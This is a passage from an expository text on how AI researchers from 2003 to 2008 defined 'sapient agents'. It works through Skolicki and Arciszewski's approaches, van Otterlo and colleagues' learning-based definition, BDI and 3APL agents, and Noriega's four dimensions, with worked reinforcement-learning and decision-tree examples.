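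A definition by autonomy would also be closer to sapience. The hungry robot is autonomous under Luck and d'Inverno's definition, although it has only two motivations and very little intelligence, while a program that could run the entire factory on somebody else's instructions is not. These two cases show that autonomy is not a higher degree of intelligence. But if setting goals from motivations were enough for sapience, the robot would be sapient and the program would not, which doesn't fit "sapience" as wisdom, as the use of reasons or as the higher capacities of a person.

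## The seven approaches of 2003

Sapient agents became a research topic in their own right at the International Conference on Integration of Knowledge Intensive Multi-Agent Systems (KIMAS), held in Boston from 30 September to 4 October 2003. A multi-agent system is a set of programs that interact, and a knowledge-intensive one relies on a large store of facts and rules. In their welcome to the 2005 edition, the organisers listed robotics, financial prediction, drug design and the evolution of language among the fields the series covered, and wrote that all of them needed to integrate knowledge and data.

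Four papers on sapience fill pages 158 to 182 of the 2003 proceedings. In *Towards computational sapience (wisdom)*, Mayorga presented a framework for wise decision and control systems as an extension of existing AI methods. In *Sapient agents*, Skolicki and Arciszewski asked how to tell sapient agents from other intelligent ones. Van Otterlo, Wiering and colleagues based their definition on learning in *A Characterization of Sapient Agents*. Cottam, Ranson and Vounckx wrote about control systems in *Sapient structures for sapient control*. Noriega, in *Sapients in a Sandbox*, takes the main features of his notion of a sapient system from a 1999 paper by Mayorga, so the idea is a few years older than the conference.

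Skolicki, a computer scientist, and Arciszewski both worked at George Mason University in Virginia. Arciszewski had been publishing on the steel skeletons of tall buildings since the early 1970s and held patents on joints for steel structures. Their idea of sapience draws heavily on engineering design, where an expert's skill is often knowing which kinds of solution to consider.

### A subclass of intelligent agents

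By 2003 so many kinds of program were called "intelligent agents" that researchers were debating how to classify them. Skolicki and Arciszewski treated sapient agents as a subclass and proposed seven approaches to distinguishing them from the rest. They drew mostly on agents for engineering design but expected the results to apply more widely.

Skolicki and Kicinger (2002) described one such agent in *Intelligent agent for designing steel skeleton structures of tall buildings*. It selected the "parent" designs for evolutionary design, in which a computer combines and alters a few parents, keeps the best offspring and repeats the process. The agent relied on an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in a field and how they relate, which covered one class of steel skeletons. It could make useful choices within that class, but it would not have helped someone design a concrete dam.

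If sapient agents are a subclass of intelligent ones, every sapient agent must be intelligent, so a well-meaning but incompetent program can't qualify. But this doesn't settle whether sapience is more than a high degree of intelligence, because a subclass can be defined by degree, as tall people are, or by a separate trait, as left-handed people are. Negrete-Martínez (2008), in *Paradigms behind a Discussion on Artificial Intelligent/Smart Systems*, uses degree, defining intelligent systems as those with the greatest degree of smartness. A similar definition of sapience would fail the third test, which requires more than a higher degree of intelligence.

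### Two versions of the classification

Skolicki and Arciszewski returned to the subject in an invited chapter, which Arciszewski, in *List of my publications and patents*, dates to 2007. It appeared in the 2008 volume *Toward Artificial Sapience*, edited by Mayorga and Perlovsky. Neither the abstract of 2003 nor that of the chapter numbers the seven approaches. Both group them by subject, and the groups differ:

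| Subject | 2003 abstract | 2008 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| knowledge | how the agent represents it | how general and many-levelled the representation and the domain knowledge are |
| emergence | goes with knowledge representation | goes with search, as "emerging patterns" that the agent identifies |
| choice of direction | exploitation against exploration, in design and in evolutionary computation | tactical decisions against global strategies, in planning, in exploring new representations and in evolutionary computation |
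| time and domain | a separate group | no separate group |
| dynamics of search | chaos theory | patterns and attractors in the agent's own search or reasoning |

The earlier abstract mostly lists topics. One is chaos theory, but naming a branch of mathematics doesn't tell an engineer what a sapient agent must be able to do. By 2008 Skolicki and Arciszewski had replaced it with an ability, writing that a sapient agent should "understand" the dynamics of its search by identifying patterns and attractors. They put "understand" in quotation marks, presumably to avoid claiming that the agent understands as a person does.

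### What the agent knows

Knowledge has many levels when it ranges from particular facts to general principles. A structural engineer may know that a certain joint failed last winter, that joints of that type are weak when a load pulls them sideways, and that the forces on any structure at rest must balance. The last principle applies to bridges, cranes and bookshelves as well as buildings. A program that had only facts about particular joints could work well for the joints in its records but not for others.

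In emergence, a whole shows a pattern that none of its parts contains. Arciszewski later co-wrote work on designing steel structures with cellular automata, which are grids where each cell follows a simple rule about its neighbours. The grid as a whole may still form a regular pattern of bracing that nobody drew. Sapience might itself emerge from an agent's simpler parts, or a sapient agent might be one that recognises emergent patterns. The 2008 wording supports the second interpretation, which is much easier to test.

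The "time and domain context" of the 2003 abstract seems to refer to how far ahead an agent looks and how wide a range of problems it can handle. An agent that designs only steel frames and judges each by its cost this year is narrow in both respects. A broader agent would also consider the cost of heating and repairing the building over fifty years, and could apply what it learned from frames to bridges.

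### How the agent searches

In this literature, exploiting means improving on what already works, and exploring means trying something that may turn out worse. Every evolutionary program does both. A program that breeds only from its best five designs and alters them slightly soon has a population of near copies, while one that alters every design drastically is searching at random and loses whatever it had found.

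An engineer can also explore by changing how she describes the problem. Suppose two towers needed extra bracing, one 120 metres high and 15 wide and the other 240 high and 30 wide. Two others did not, one 60 high and 20 wide and the other 240 high and 60 wide. No cut-off for height or width alone separates the two pairs, but height divided by width is 8 for both towers that needed bracing and 3 and 4 for the others. A learning program that constructs a new quantity like this is doing constructive induction, which Arciszewski and two colleagues called "the Key to Design Creativity" in the title of a 1995 paper.

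The contrast between tactics and strategy is similar. A program that repairs a library catalogue makes a tactical decision when it chooses which record to fix next. It makes a strategic decision when it works out that most faults come from one supplier's data and fixes the import procedure first, even though this repairs no records today.

The last group uses the idea of an attractor, from the mathematics of changing systems. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which a system tends from many different starting points. A marble in a bowl, for example, ends up at the bottom wherever it is released. An attractor can also be a cycle, as when a design program repeatedly stiffens a frame until it is too heavy, then lightens it until it is too flexible. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until two runs look very different, but both may stay within the same limited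 set of states. Two searches could therefore produce very different-looking buildings without leaving one family of designs, and an agent that compared only the finished drawings might not notice this.

### A search with two peaks

A small example shows what it would take for a program to recognise an attractor in its own search. Suppose that there are sixteen designs, numbered 0 to 15, and that each has a quality, or "height". In order, the heights are

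1, 2, 3, 4, **5**, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, **9**, 7, 5.

Design 4 is a peak of height 5, and design 13 is a peak of height 9. A computer could check all sixteen designs, but a building with 60 yes-or-no choices has over a billion billion versions. Checking a million per second would take more than 36,000 years, so real programs have to search rather than check every version.

A fixed hill-climber moves to the higher of the two designs next to its current one if that improves its height, and otherwise stops. Starting from design 2, it moves to design 3 and then to design 4, which has height 5. It stops at design 4 because designs 3 and 5 both have height 4.

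A second program uses the same rule but records its searches. Its searches from designs 0, 2 and 6 all ended at design 4. It concludes that its way of moving leads it there, and changes its representation. It now writes each design's number as four binary digits, which stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, rather than treating the number as a position in a row. Two designs count as neighbours if they differ in one digit. Design 4 is 0100. Changing the first digit gives 1100, which is design 12, with height 7. From there, changing the last digit gives 1101, which is design 13.

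| Representation | Designs visited, with heights in brackets | Final height |
|---|---|---|
| row of numbers only | 2 (3), 3 (4), 4 (5) | 5 |
| binary digits only | 2 (3), 3 (4), 11 (5) | 5 |
| row of numbers, then binary digits | 2 (3), 3 (4), 4 (5), 12 (7), 13 (9) | 9 |

Changing representation at the right moment helps because a trap in one representation is often not a trap in the other. The binary representation is no better in itself, since a climber that used it from the start would also get stuck at height 5, though at a different design.

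The program's record doesn't show whether a better design exists, because all its searches would end at design 4 even if that were the only peak. The program has learned that its own way of searching leads to design 4, and the switch is based on a guess that this method, rather than a lack of better designs, keeps it at 5. Here the guess is right. If it had been wrong, the program would have lost only the time it took to check a few more designs.

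### Where a threshold could lie

Most of the approaches clearly distinguish some intelligent agents from others, so they can pass the first test. Engineers can also assess an agent on each, at least roughly, by inspecting its knowledge base, counting the domains in which it works, and measuring how often it tries something new. But nearly all of these distinctions are matters of degree. In their 2008 abstract, Skolicki and Arciszewski themselves make the first distinction depend on how general and many-levelled an agent's knowledge is. If an agent for steel frames isn't sapient, it is hard to believe that adding concrete frames, or timber ones after that, makes it sapient.

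This problem is worse for exploration, because more exploration isn't always better. An agent that explores all the time never uses what it finds, so the definition would need an upper limit as well as a lower one. The right amount also depends on the task. A firm with a year to design a bridge has time for many more failed ideas than one with a week.

Noriega, who considers his notion of sapience compatible with Skolicki and Arciszewski's, accepts thresholds. He describes sapience as a complex quality that results from a set of capabilities, and proposes to assess whether an agent's proficiency in them lies "within some objective thresholds". He also holds that a sapient system has an explicit purpose and that performance indicators measure its competence for that purpose. This gives engineers a reasonable way to choose a threshold for, say, controlling a city's traffic. But an agent could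 then be sapient for one job and not another, and the threshold would mark how good it had to be at the job.

Defining sapience as breadth would also reduce it to a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, since an agent that succeeds in more domains scores higher by definition. General knowledge and well-timed exploration have much the same problem, because they seem valuable mainly for leading to success in more environments.

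It is also unclear how many of the seven approaches an agent has to satisfy. If each were a yes-or-no condition and an agent could satisfy any combination of them, there would be 128 possible combinations. Of these, 127 would count as sapient if one condition were enough, but only one would if all seven were necessary. The word "approaches" suggests that Skolicki and Arciszewski were offering alternative ways to define sapience, in which case the same agent could be sapient under one and not under another.

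### Does recognising one's own search escape the objection?

The ability to recognise patterns in one's own search looks more promising, because a program either has some record of how its searches go or has none, and the fixed hill-climber has none. But reacting when stuck isn't enough. A programmer could give the hill-climber the extra rule "If no neighbour is higher, switch to binary digits." It would then follow the same path from design 2 to height 9, but it would also apply the rule at design 13, where there is nothing better to find. Many ordinary optimisation programs have a similar rule, such as restarting after fifty rounds without improvement, so if that were enough for sapience, the definition would exclude very little.

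A stricter version could require the program to predict its own searches. The program with the record can correctly predict that a search through the row of numbers would end at design 4 if it began at design 1, 5 or 7. The program with the extra rule has no information on which to base a prediction. This requirement meets the second test, since researchers can compare the predictions with what happens. It also provides a lower limit, because a program whose predictions are no better than guesses hasn't recognised anything.

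Above that limit the ability still comes in degrees. The program has only ever finished at design 4, so it would presumably predict the same for a search from design 10, which ends at 13. It would have to try some starting points on the right to discover that there are two attractors, and more to locate the boundary between them. The objection about thresholds therefore still applies, but it is weaker, because we now have a reason to put the line between having none of the ability and having some.

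For the third test, this landscape allows a more successful searcher that lacks the ability and a less successful one that has it. Nine of the sixteen starting points lead the fixed hill-climber to the lower peak, if it goes left from the valley at design 8. A program that ran it from five random starting points and kept the best result would miss the higher peak with a probability of (9/16)⁵, or about 6 per cent, so it would reach height 9 about 94 per cent of the time without recognising anything about its searches. Another program could correctly predict that its searches from the left would end at design 4 but have no other representation to try, and so stay at height 5. One landscape is little evidence about general intelligence, but it shows that a program can have the ability and still search less successfully than one without it. Since about 2020, researchers who define wisdom through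 metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, have developed a broader version of this idea.

This ability may not deserve the name "sapience", because both programs take the heights as given. Suppose height stood for how little steel a frame needs, and the frame at design 13 swayed enough in the wind to make people on the top floors ill. A program with a perfect map of the attractors in its search would still recommend that design. In their abstracts, Skolicki and Arciszewski describe what an agent knows and how it searches, but give no criterion for whether it is searching for the right thing.

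## Definition by learning one's own beliefs, goals and rules, from 2003

Van Otterlo and colleagues define a sapient agent as "a cognitive agent that learns its cognitive state and capabilities through experience". It has to learn its beliefs, goals, plans and reasoning rules for itself. If designers supply all of them, the agent is only cognitive. The definition was presented in the 2003 proceedings and revised for the 2008 volume.

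This definition is more concrete than most of Skolicki and Arciszewski's approaches because it relies on tools that already existed: a model of how agents deliberate, a programming language for writing such agents, and a mathematical theory of learning from reward. Its requirements depend on what these tools allow an agent to change.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model began with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners. Rao and Georgeff later gave it a formal logic, and programmers built languages based on it. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, explain its three main terms. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about the world, itself and other agents, and they may be incomplete or false. Desires are the states of affairs it would like to bring about, and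 they may conflict, as when a person wants to spend Saturday both at the sea and on her tax return. Intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing, and these must be consistent, so she can't sensibly intend to do both.

A BDI agent repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs:

1. It senses its environment.
2. A belief revision function combines the new information with its existing beliefs and resolves conflicts.
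3. An option generation function produces desires from the updated beliefs and current intentions.
4. A filter keeps the desires that are achievable and compatible, and these become intentions.
5. The agent picks a plan for an intention and acts.

BOID's method of generating goals is one way to carry out the third step. In most BDI systems, programmers write the plans in advance and the agent chooses among them. Such an agent can respond sensibly to a changing world without ever improving its plans.

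### A small agent in 3APL

Van Otterlo and colleagues wanted definitions that a programmer could use, and two of them, Dastani and Meyer, had worked on a suitable language, 3APL. Meyer was one of the four researchers who introduced it in 1999, and Dastani co-wrote a 2003 extension that gave agents explicit goals.

Consider a program that controls a robot arm in the blocks world, a toy problem in which blocks stand on a table or on one another and the arm moves one block at a time. Block c is on block a, while a and b are on the table. A 3APL program for the arm would contain four kinds of thing:

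- beliefs, such as "c is on a", and general ones such as "a block is clear if nothing is on it";
- goals, such as "a is on b";
- plans, which are sequences of actions, such as "move a onto b";
- reasoning rules, which connect the other three.

Two reasoning rules are enough for this example:

$$\text{on}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{true} \mid \text{move}(X,Y)$$

$$\text{move}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{on}(Z,X) \mid \text{move}(Z,\text{table});\ \text{move}(X,Y)$$

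The left-hand side gives the goal or plan to which the rule applies. The part between the arrow and the bar states what the agent must believe, and the part after the bar gives the plan it should adopt. Capital letters stand for any block. The first rule turns the goal of having X on Y into a plan to move X onto Y. The second changes that plan if some block Z is on top of X, so that the arm first puts Z on the table.

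The agent starts with the goal "a is on b" and adopts the plan of moving a onto b. It believes that c is on a, so it applies the second rule and adds a step. It then moves c to the table, updates its beliefs, moves a onto b and drops the goal. Dastani and colleagues proposed in 2003 that programmers should also be able to write the deliberation cycle, which sets the order of these operations. For instance, it determines whether the agent looks for reasons to revise a plan before every action or only after a failure.

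The programmer supplied everything in the program except the current positions of the blocks, and made a mistake. Neither rule checks whether something is already on Y. If c were on b instead of on a, the arm would try to put a on an occupied block and fail. It would fail the same way the next day, because the program cannot change its rules.

### Learning from reward

The technique that van Otterlo and colleagues name for changing an agent's contents is a form of reinforcement learning. In the ordinary form, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and estimates how much future reward each action will lead to. A standard method, Q-learning, updates the estimate after every action:

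$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where

- $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$;
- $r$ is the reward that it has just received;
- $s'$ is the new situation, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action there;
- $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
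- $\alpha$ is the learning rate, also between 0 and 1, which controls how far the estimate moves.

The expression in square brackets is the difference between what the action now seems to be worth and what the agent had expected it to be worth.

Suppose that the arm has ten blocks and earns a reward of 1 when all of them are on the table, and nothing before that. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ be 0.9. Two blocks are still standing on others, and the arm moves one of them to the table. It had estimated the value of this move at 0.4. It receives no reward, but it now estimates its best next move at 0.8. The new estimate is

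$$0.4 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.4) = 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.56$$

The correct value is 0.9, because the last move is worth 1 and this one comes a step earlier. With enough practice, the estimate will approach 0.9. Nobody has told the arm which moves are good. It can learn from a move that earned nothing because that move led to a more promising situation.

### One rule for millions of arrangements

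The simplest learner of this kind keeps a table with a separate estimate for each move in each arrangement. Three blocks have 13 arrangements: six in which they form one tower, six with a tower of two and a single block, and one with every block on the table. For $n$ blocks the number is

$$N(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{n!}{k!}\binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

where $k$ is the number of towers, counting a single block as a tower. To see why, line up the blocks in any of $n!$ orders and cut the line in $k-1$ of its $n-1$ gaps. Dividing by $k!$ is necessary because it doesn't matter which tower comes first on the table. Ten blocks have 58,941,091 arrangements. A table learner that has mastered one of them knows nothing about the same arrangement with blocks a and b exchanged.

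Relational reinforcement learning describes situations and actions in terms of objects and their relations, so it can express a rule such as "if a clear block is standing on another block, move it to the table". This rule applies in 58,941,090 of the arrangements, all except the one in which the task is already complete. Following it also completes the task in the fewest possible moves, because each move can add at most one tower.

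Learning also becomes faster. Of the ten-block arrangements, 3,240 have exactly two blocks standing on others. In 720 of these, the two blocks are in one tower of three, and the arm can move only the top one to the table. In the other 2,520, they are in separate towers of two, and the arm can move either. A table would need 5,760 entries for moves like the one in the example. If a relational learner treats all these moves as one class, the change from 0.4 to 0.56 applies to all of them at once.

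The learner usually has to find the classes itself. A common method is a regression tree, which sorts situations by a series of yes-or-no questions and stores a value at the end of each branch. In early experiments, relational learners trained on three to five blocks could also perform with ten. *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* describes a robotic manipulation system that built towers taller than any in its training and arranged blocks in pyramids without further training. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) applies relational learning with regression trees to three Atari video games, where the objects are moving shapes on a screen.

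Grouping can also go wrong. If the task is to put a on b, moving a clear block to the table helps when that block is on top of a but wastes time when it is on top of d. A learner that groups both moves together will settle on an estimate between the two correct values, which is wrong for each. Van Otterlo had argued in 2002 that agents need to generalize properly to reuse what they have learned in new situations, and that this requires richer representations than the usual ones.

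### Which parts an agent could learn

Van Otterlo and colleagues hold that several aspects of a cognitive agent can develop through learning. For the arm, learning each kind of content might mean the following:

| Component | What the programmer would otherwise write | What the arm could learn |
|---|---|---|
| beliefs | "a block is clear if nothing is on it" | that large blocks fall off small ones |
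| goals | "a is on b" | that it pays to clear the table before starting to build |
| plans | "move c to the table, then move a onto b" | a reusable routine for uncovering any block |
| reasoning rules | when to adopt the plan of moving X onto Y | that Y must be clear first |

Reasoning rules are the closest match to relational reinforcement learning. Once the learner has a good value estimate for every class of situation and move, the best move for each class of situation amounts to a rule, with the situation as its condition and the move as its action.

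The reward formula alone isn't enough for beliefs, because it estimates the value of actions but doesn't explain why they succeed. *Should I do that* addresses this with a robot that plans by logical inference from what it knows. When a plan fails and the robot can't explain the failure, it takes this as evidence that it is missing a general fact about its domain. It searches for that fact by reinforcement learning, generalizes from the specific cases it finds, and adds the result to its knowledge. The researchers tested the method in the blocks world and in a second domain called Robot Butler. A robot that discovered in this way that large blocks fall off small ones would have learned a belief in the full sense, since it could use the belief in plans it had never tried.

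Plans can develop through hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats a sequence of actions as a single step. Once the arm learns to uncover a block by removing everything above it, it can use "uncover X" in larger plans and learn when that is worth doing.

Goals are the difficult component. The arm can learn that it gets more reward by first adopting the goal of a clear table, but the value of that goal depends on the reward for building. Whether this counts as learning a goal or only a means matters for the whole definition.

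### Other agents and emotions

Van Otterlo and colleagues discuss company, emotion and interaction with humans as further important features of sapient agents, but their definition includes neither company nor emotion.

Other agents can save a learner a lot of time. An arm that is told which blocks fall off, or watches another arm drop one, doesn't need to make the mistake itself. But other agents also make learning harder, because Q-learning works best when the same action in the same situation keeps producing the same range of results. If a second arm is learning at the same table, the value of putting c down in a certain place depends on what the second arm currently tends to do there, and that changes as it learns. Wiering, another of the four, had studied this kind of problem in traffic-light control, where the best setting at one junction depends on the traffic other junctions send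 it.

For emotions, they cite a psychological theory by Ortony, Clore and Collins, which analyses emotions as reactions to events, agents and objects in light of a person's goals, standards and tastes. A designer can express part of this theory in terms a cognitive agent already has. Fear, for example, might consist of a belief that some event threatens an important goal and a tendency to put that goal first. A program with such a mechanism needn't feel afraid, so requiring one would not make sentience a condition of sapience.

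They also cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described patients with damage to the front of the brain who still did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions in their own lives. He attributed this to the loss of the emotional reactions that normally guide choices. If he was right, emotion contributes something to good judgement that intelligence tests don't measure, and this would be a promising basis for defining sapience as wisdom. But an agent could satisfy the definition without having emotions or ever having met another agent.

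### Learning when to adopt a plan

Guerra-Hernández and Ortíz-Hernández applied the definition to BDI agents in the 2008 volume. They admired the BDI model's philosophical and logical foundations but thought its lack of learning and social abilities was a serious limitation for building sapient agents. Their agents use failures to learn when to adopt a plan.

Guerra-Hernández later worked out the details with two colleagues for Jason, a widely used Java-based system for programming BDI agents. González-Alarcón, Grimaldo and Guerra-Hernández, in *Jason Intentional Learning*, give an operational semantics for the process, meaning a set of exact rules for how each state of the running program leads to the next. A plan in Jason has a trigger, such as a new goal, a context, which lists the conditions for using the plan, and a body, which lists what to do. The agent learns only the context, as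 follows:

1. The designer marks a plan as learnable.
2. Whenever the agent finishes or abandons the plan, it stores an example consisting of the plan's name, its own beliefs, and whether the plan succeeded.
3. After a failure, it suspends what it was doing and collects all its examples of that plan.
4. It builds a logical decision tree that separates the successes from the failures.
5. It turns the tree into a condition. If this condition isn't simply equivalent to the old context or more general than it, it replaces the old one.

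At each branch of the tree, the agent picks the question with the highest gain ratio. This is the amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about success, divided by the uncertainty about which answer a given example will have. Suppose that the arm has a learnable plan for moving X onto Y, with an empty context, and has used it eight times, with five successes and three failures. The uncertainty about success is

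$$-\tfrac{5}{8}\log_2\tfrac{5}{8} - \tfrac{3}{8}\log_2\tfrac{3}{8} \approx 0.954 \text{ bits}$$

The arm considers two questions:

| Question | If yes | If no | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Y clear? | 5 successes, 0 failures | 0 successes, 3 failures | 0.954 / 0.954 = 1 |
| Is X red? | 3 successes, 1 failure | 2 successes, 2 failures | 0.049 / 1 = 0.049 |

The arm chooses the first question, which separates the examples perfectly, and "Y is clear" becomes the context of the plan. This corrects the programmer's mistake, so the next time c is standing on b, the arm won't try to put a there.

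The arm won't know how to remove c either. González-Alarcón and colleagues restrict the term "intentional learning" to cases where the plans are fixed in advance, so if the programmer never wrote a plan for uncovering b, the arm can only learn to avoid the failure. Agiollo and Omicini describe the 2008 agents as using failures to generate new plans, but these plans are new only in a weak sense, since their contexts change and their actions stay the same.

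If the examples yield no better context than the old one, the agent continues as before. González-Alarcón and colleagues leave recovery from such cases to future work and suggest social learning, in which an agent learns from the good or bad effects of what happens to others. Guerra-Hernández and Ortíz-Hernández had already reported that both individual and social learning worked in their own BDI interpreter and that they had moved the system to Jason. A protocol based on agents adopting one another's goals kept the group consistent.

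González-Alarcón and colleagues refer to earlier experiments on how agents' performance improves when they learn after a failed plan. This improvement shows that the learning is useful, but not that the agents are sapient, because a programmer could achieve the same improvement by adding "Y is clear" by hand. Guerra-Hernández and Ortíz-Hernández claimed only that their agents seemed closer to what van Otterlo and colleagues had described, which is fair because the agents learn one part of their plans and don't change their goals.

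### What learning BDI agents learn today

Agiollo and Omicini's survey shows that this has changed little for goals. They examined 98 papers on machine learning in BDI and similarly structured agents, and grouped them by which part of the agent uses machine learning, with some papers in more than one group.

| Part of the agent | Papers |
|---|---|
| planning | 62 |
| representing beliefs | 46 |
| representing desires | 15 (the text mentions only six) |
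| revising beliefs | 7 |
| filtering intentions | 3 |
| generating options | 0 |

Option generation is the step in which an agent works out which goals it might pursue. None of the papers explicitly apply machine learning to it. Agiollo and Omicini suggest this is because the step needs high reliability, while learned models give probabilistic and sometimes fabricated results. The absence also reflects how they sorted the papers. They list work on autotelic agents, which generate their own goals, under planning, and they note that many recent systems generate options implicitly, without a separate component.

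Many of the papers on desires use a neural network to infer what another agent wants, which helps an agent to cooperate but doesn't give it any goals. In two recent systems, a person states the goals in ordinary language and a language model translates them for the agent, so the agent's goals still come from somebody else, as the town library program's did.

Only 25 of the 98 papers let the agent keep updating its learned model while it works. The other 73 train the model once, before the agent starts, and 43 of those rely on large pre-trained models to cope with new situations. The definition requires an agent to learn "through experience", and it is debatable whether training beforehand qualifies. The arm's image recognition may have been learned from a million photographs that people took and labelled, and it is odd to call those photographs the arm's experience. The same difficulty arises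 for language-model agents whose weights stay fixed in use.

The definition is also hard to apply to a system with no identifiable beliefs or goals, because nobody can check which of them it learned. Agiollo and Omicini share Ricci and colleagues' concern that agent builders increasingly ignore terms such as belief and desire, because a large model seems to work without them. An observer could still describe such a system in those terms, but the description would then be the observer's choice.

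### When a change counts as learning

By learning one's cognitive state, van Otterlo and colleagues presumably meant more than revising a belief, as the arm does when it sees that c is on the table and not on a. Every BDI agent revises its beliefs, so counting this as learning would make almost every cognitive agent sapient. Relational reinforcement learning also produces general rules, so a reasonable interpretation is that the agent must learn something that applies to cases it hasn't observed, such as "large blocks fall off small ones" rather than "c is on the table".

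Researchers can test for this by running two copies of the same agent. They give one copy a week with blocks that all stack well and the other a week with small blocks that topple under large ones. Then they give both copies the same new set of blocks. If the copies can only perceive, they now have the same beliefs about their surroundings and will behave identically. If they can learn, the second copy will avoid putting a large block on a small one. In a 3APL or Jason agent, the researchers can also read the beliefs, rules and contexts to see exactly what changed, so the evidence is much better than it was for the hungry robot's motivations.

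The definition is less clear about how much an agent has to learn, such as whether learning one context out of fifty is enough. Requiring it to learn everything would be too strict, because a program with no initial rules couldn't learn. Q-learning is a rule that somebody wrote, and people are also born with some ability to learn.

### A weak learner and a fixed expert

Four imaginary versions of the arm show how the definition treats skill:

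| Agent | Skill with ten blocks | Does it learn? | Sapient under the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| expert with handwritten rules | excellent | no | no |
| novice that revises its rules and goals | poor | yes | yes |
| former novice whose owners have switched learning off | excellent | no longer | unclear |
| new copy of the former novice, with learning on | excellent | it can, but has had no experience of its own | unclear |

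The first two rows suggest that the definition describes more than a high degree of competence. The novice counts as sapient even though it drops half its blocks, while the expert, which never drops one, does not. Unlike the expert, the novice learns from its mistakes. This classification may seem backwards to anyone who uses "sapient" to mean wise.

The other two rows depend on whether sapience means being able to learn or having learned. If it means being able to learn, the former novice lost it when its owners changed a setting, although its knowledge and behaviour did not change that day, and the new copy gained it immediately. If it means having learned, the former novice keeps it and the copy lacks it, although their beliefs and rules are identical. The present tense of "learns" suggests the first interpretation, while "through experience" suggests the second.

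A more serious objection is that learning may already be part of intelligence. Van Otterlo himself wrote in 2002 that it was generally agreed that intelligent agents should be capable of learning. If so, the expert in the first row isn't an intelligent agent at all, and "sapient" adds little to "intelligent and cognitive". Not requiring intelligent agents to learn avoids this problem, but it returns with Legg and Hutter's measure. No programmer can write the right rules for every environment in advance, so an agent that does well in a very wide range of them has to adapt to what it finds. In the button game, the best agent was one that switched when its presses earned no reward. The expert with handwritten rules is excellent only with blocks and would have a low overall score.

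So a weak agent can learn, and an agent that is highly intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense almost has to. Sapience would then be something agents acquire on the way to high intelligence. But this objection covers only learning about the environment. An agent can score well on their measure while always pursuing the same reward, so the ability to learn its own goals, which the definition suggests, would add something to intelligence.

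### Can an agent learn its goals from reward?

Suppose that the arm earns 1 for each finished tower and can choose between starting to build at once and first adopting the goal of a clear table. It estimates the value of clearing first at 0.2. It tries this, finishes a tower and receives the reward. For simplicity, treat the whole attempt as one step after which nothing follows. The new estimate is

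$$0.2 + 0.5\,(1 - 0.2) = 0.6$$

After a few more successes, the arm adopts the goal of a clear table whenever it has to build. No programmer gave it that goal, and the arm holds it only as a means to the reward. If its owners start rewarding speed and clearing the table takes too long, the estimate will fall and the arm will drop the goal.

In the update formula, each reward changes $Q$ but not the source of $r$. An agent that learns only in this way can therefore revise every goal below the reward but can't question whether the reward is worth pursuing. Luck and d'Inverno's robot couldn't question its motivations either. Unlike that robot, van Otterlo and colleagues' agent can discover for itself which goals serve its reward.

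The definition leaves out the social environment, but that environment could matter more than this suggests. One reason is that an agent might learn more basic goals from other agents. Children pick up many of their aims from parents and friends, and keep some of them even after any reward for having them ends. A designer could let the arm adopt goals it observes in people, without first checking whether they bring reward. The arm would then have goals that came from neither its programmer nor its reward. But unless it had some way to choose between them, it would adopt a careless builder's aims as readily as a careful one's.

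Learning from experience also doesn't ensure that a change is an improvement. Suppose the arm estimates the value of touching red blocks at zero, but one day a late reward arrives just after it happens to touch one. Its estimate rises to 0.5. After a few more coincidences, the arm may spend its time between tasks touching red blocks. It has changed its cognitive state through experience, as van Otterlo and colleagues' definition requires, but it has become more foolish. The definition doesn't require that what an agent learns be true or that its new goals be better than the old ones.

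## Definitions by knowledge and judgement in the 2008 volume

Several contributors to *Toward Artificial Sapience* used "sapience" to mean wisdom, so they wanted a sapient agent to be able to learn, have good knowledge, and judge well with it.

Mayorga and Perlovsky's volume has sixteen chapters and is still the fullest collection of proposals on the subject. It came out in December 2007 with a 2008 copyright date, so Arciszewski lists his chapter under 2007. In its description of the book, the publisher asks whether anyone could yet model smart systems well enough to justify talking about sapience.

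Some chapters each propose a single ingredient of sapience. One examines whether creativity can be described formally and draws on abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for proposing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. In another, Weigand argues for "DBI, not BDI", putting desires before beliefs. The proposals by Noriega, Mayorga and Perlovsky are more general.

### Noriega's four dimensions

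Noriega first defines a sapient system as a computational entity that interacts with its environment, learns and adapts, can create knowledge, and "produces sound judgement". Plenty of programs already learned and adapted in 2008, so the definition relies mostly on creating knowledge and judging soundly to set sapient systems apart. Noriega admits that both terms are vague and replaces them with "insight", which he explains by listing the kinds of behaviour that would show it.

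His second definition describes an autonomous entity whose social behaviour combines capabilities along four dimensions. He suggests traffic control in a large city as one application, so the example in the last column of the table is a hypothetical program that runs the lights at one junction.

| Dimension | Noriega's examples | What the junction program might do |
|---|---|---|
| competence | stable, predictable, successful | keep cars moving through the rush hour |
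| social | coordinate, communicate, negotiate, commit | agree with the next junction on when to release cars |
| survival | adapt, repair, compensate, delegate, reproduce | work around a broken sensor |
| insight | deliberate, innovate, validate, assume responsibility | invent a new timing plan and test it before using it |

Noriega included the social dimension because he thought AI had spent fifty years on the intelligence of individuals. He expected the internet, computers embedded in everyday objects, and nanotechnology to create huge numbers of devices that had to act together. He also hoped that AI might approach general intelligence through social processes, after failing to reach it by studying individuals.

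A computer worm would do quite well on three of the dimensions, because it spreads reliably, its copies can exchange instructions, and it repairs and reproduces itself. Only insight could therefore exclude worms from the definition. But deliberation, innovation and validation are as hard to separate from high intelligence as most of Skolicki and Arciszewski's approaches were.

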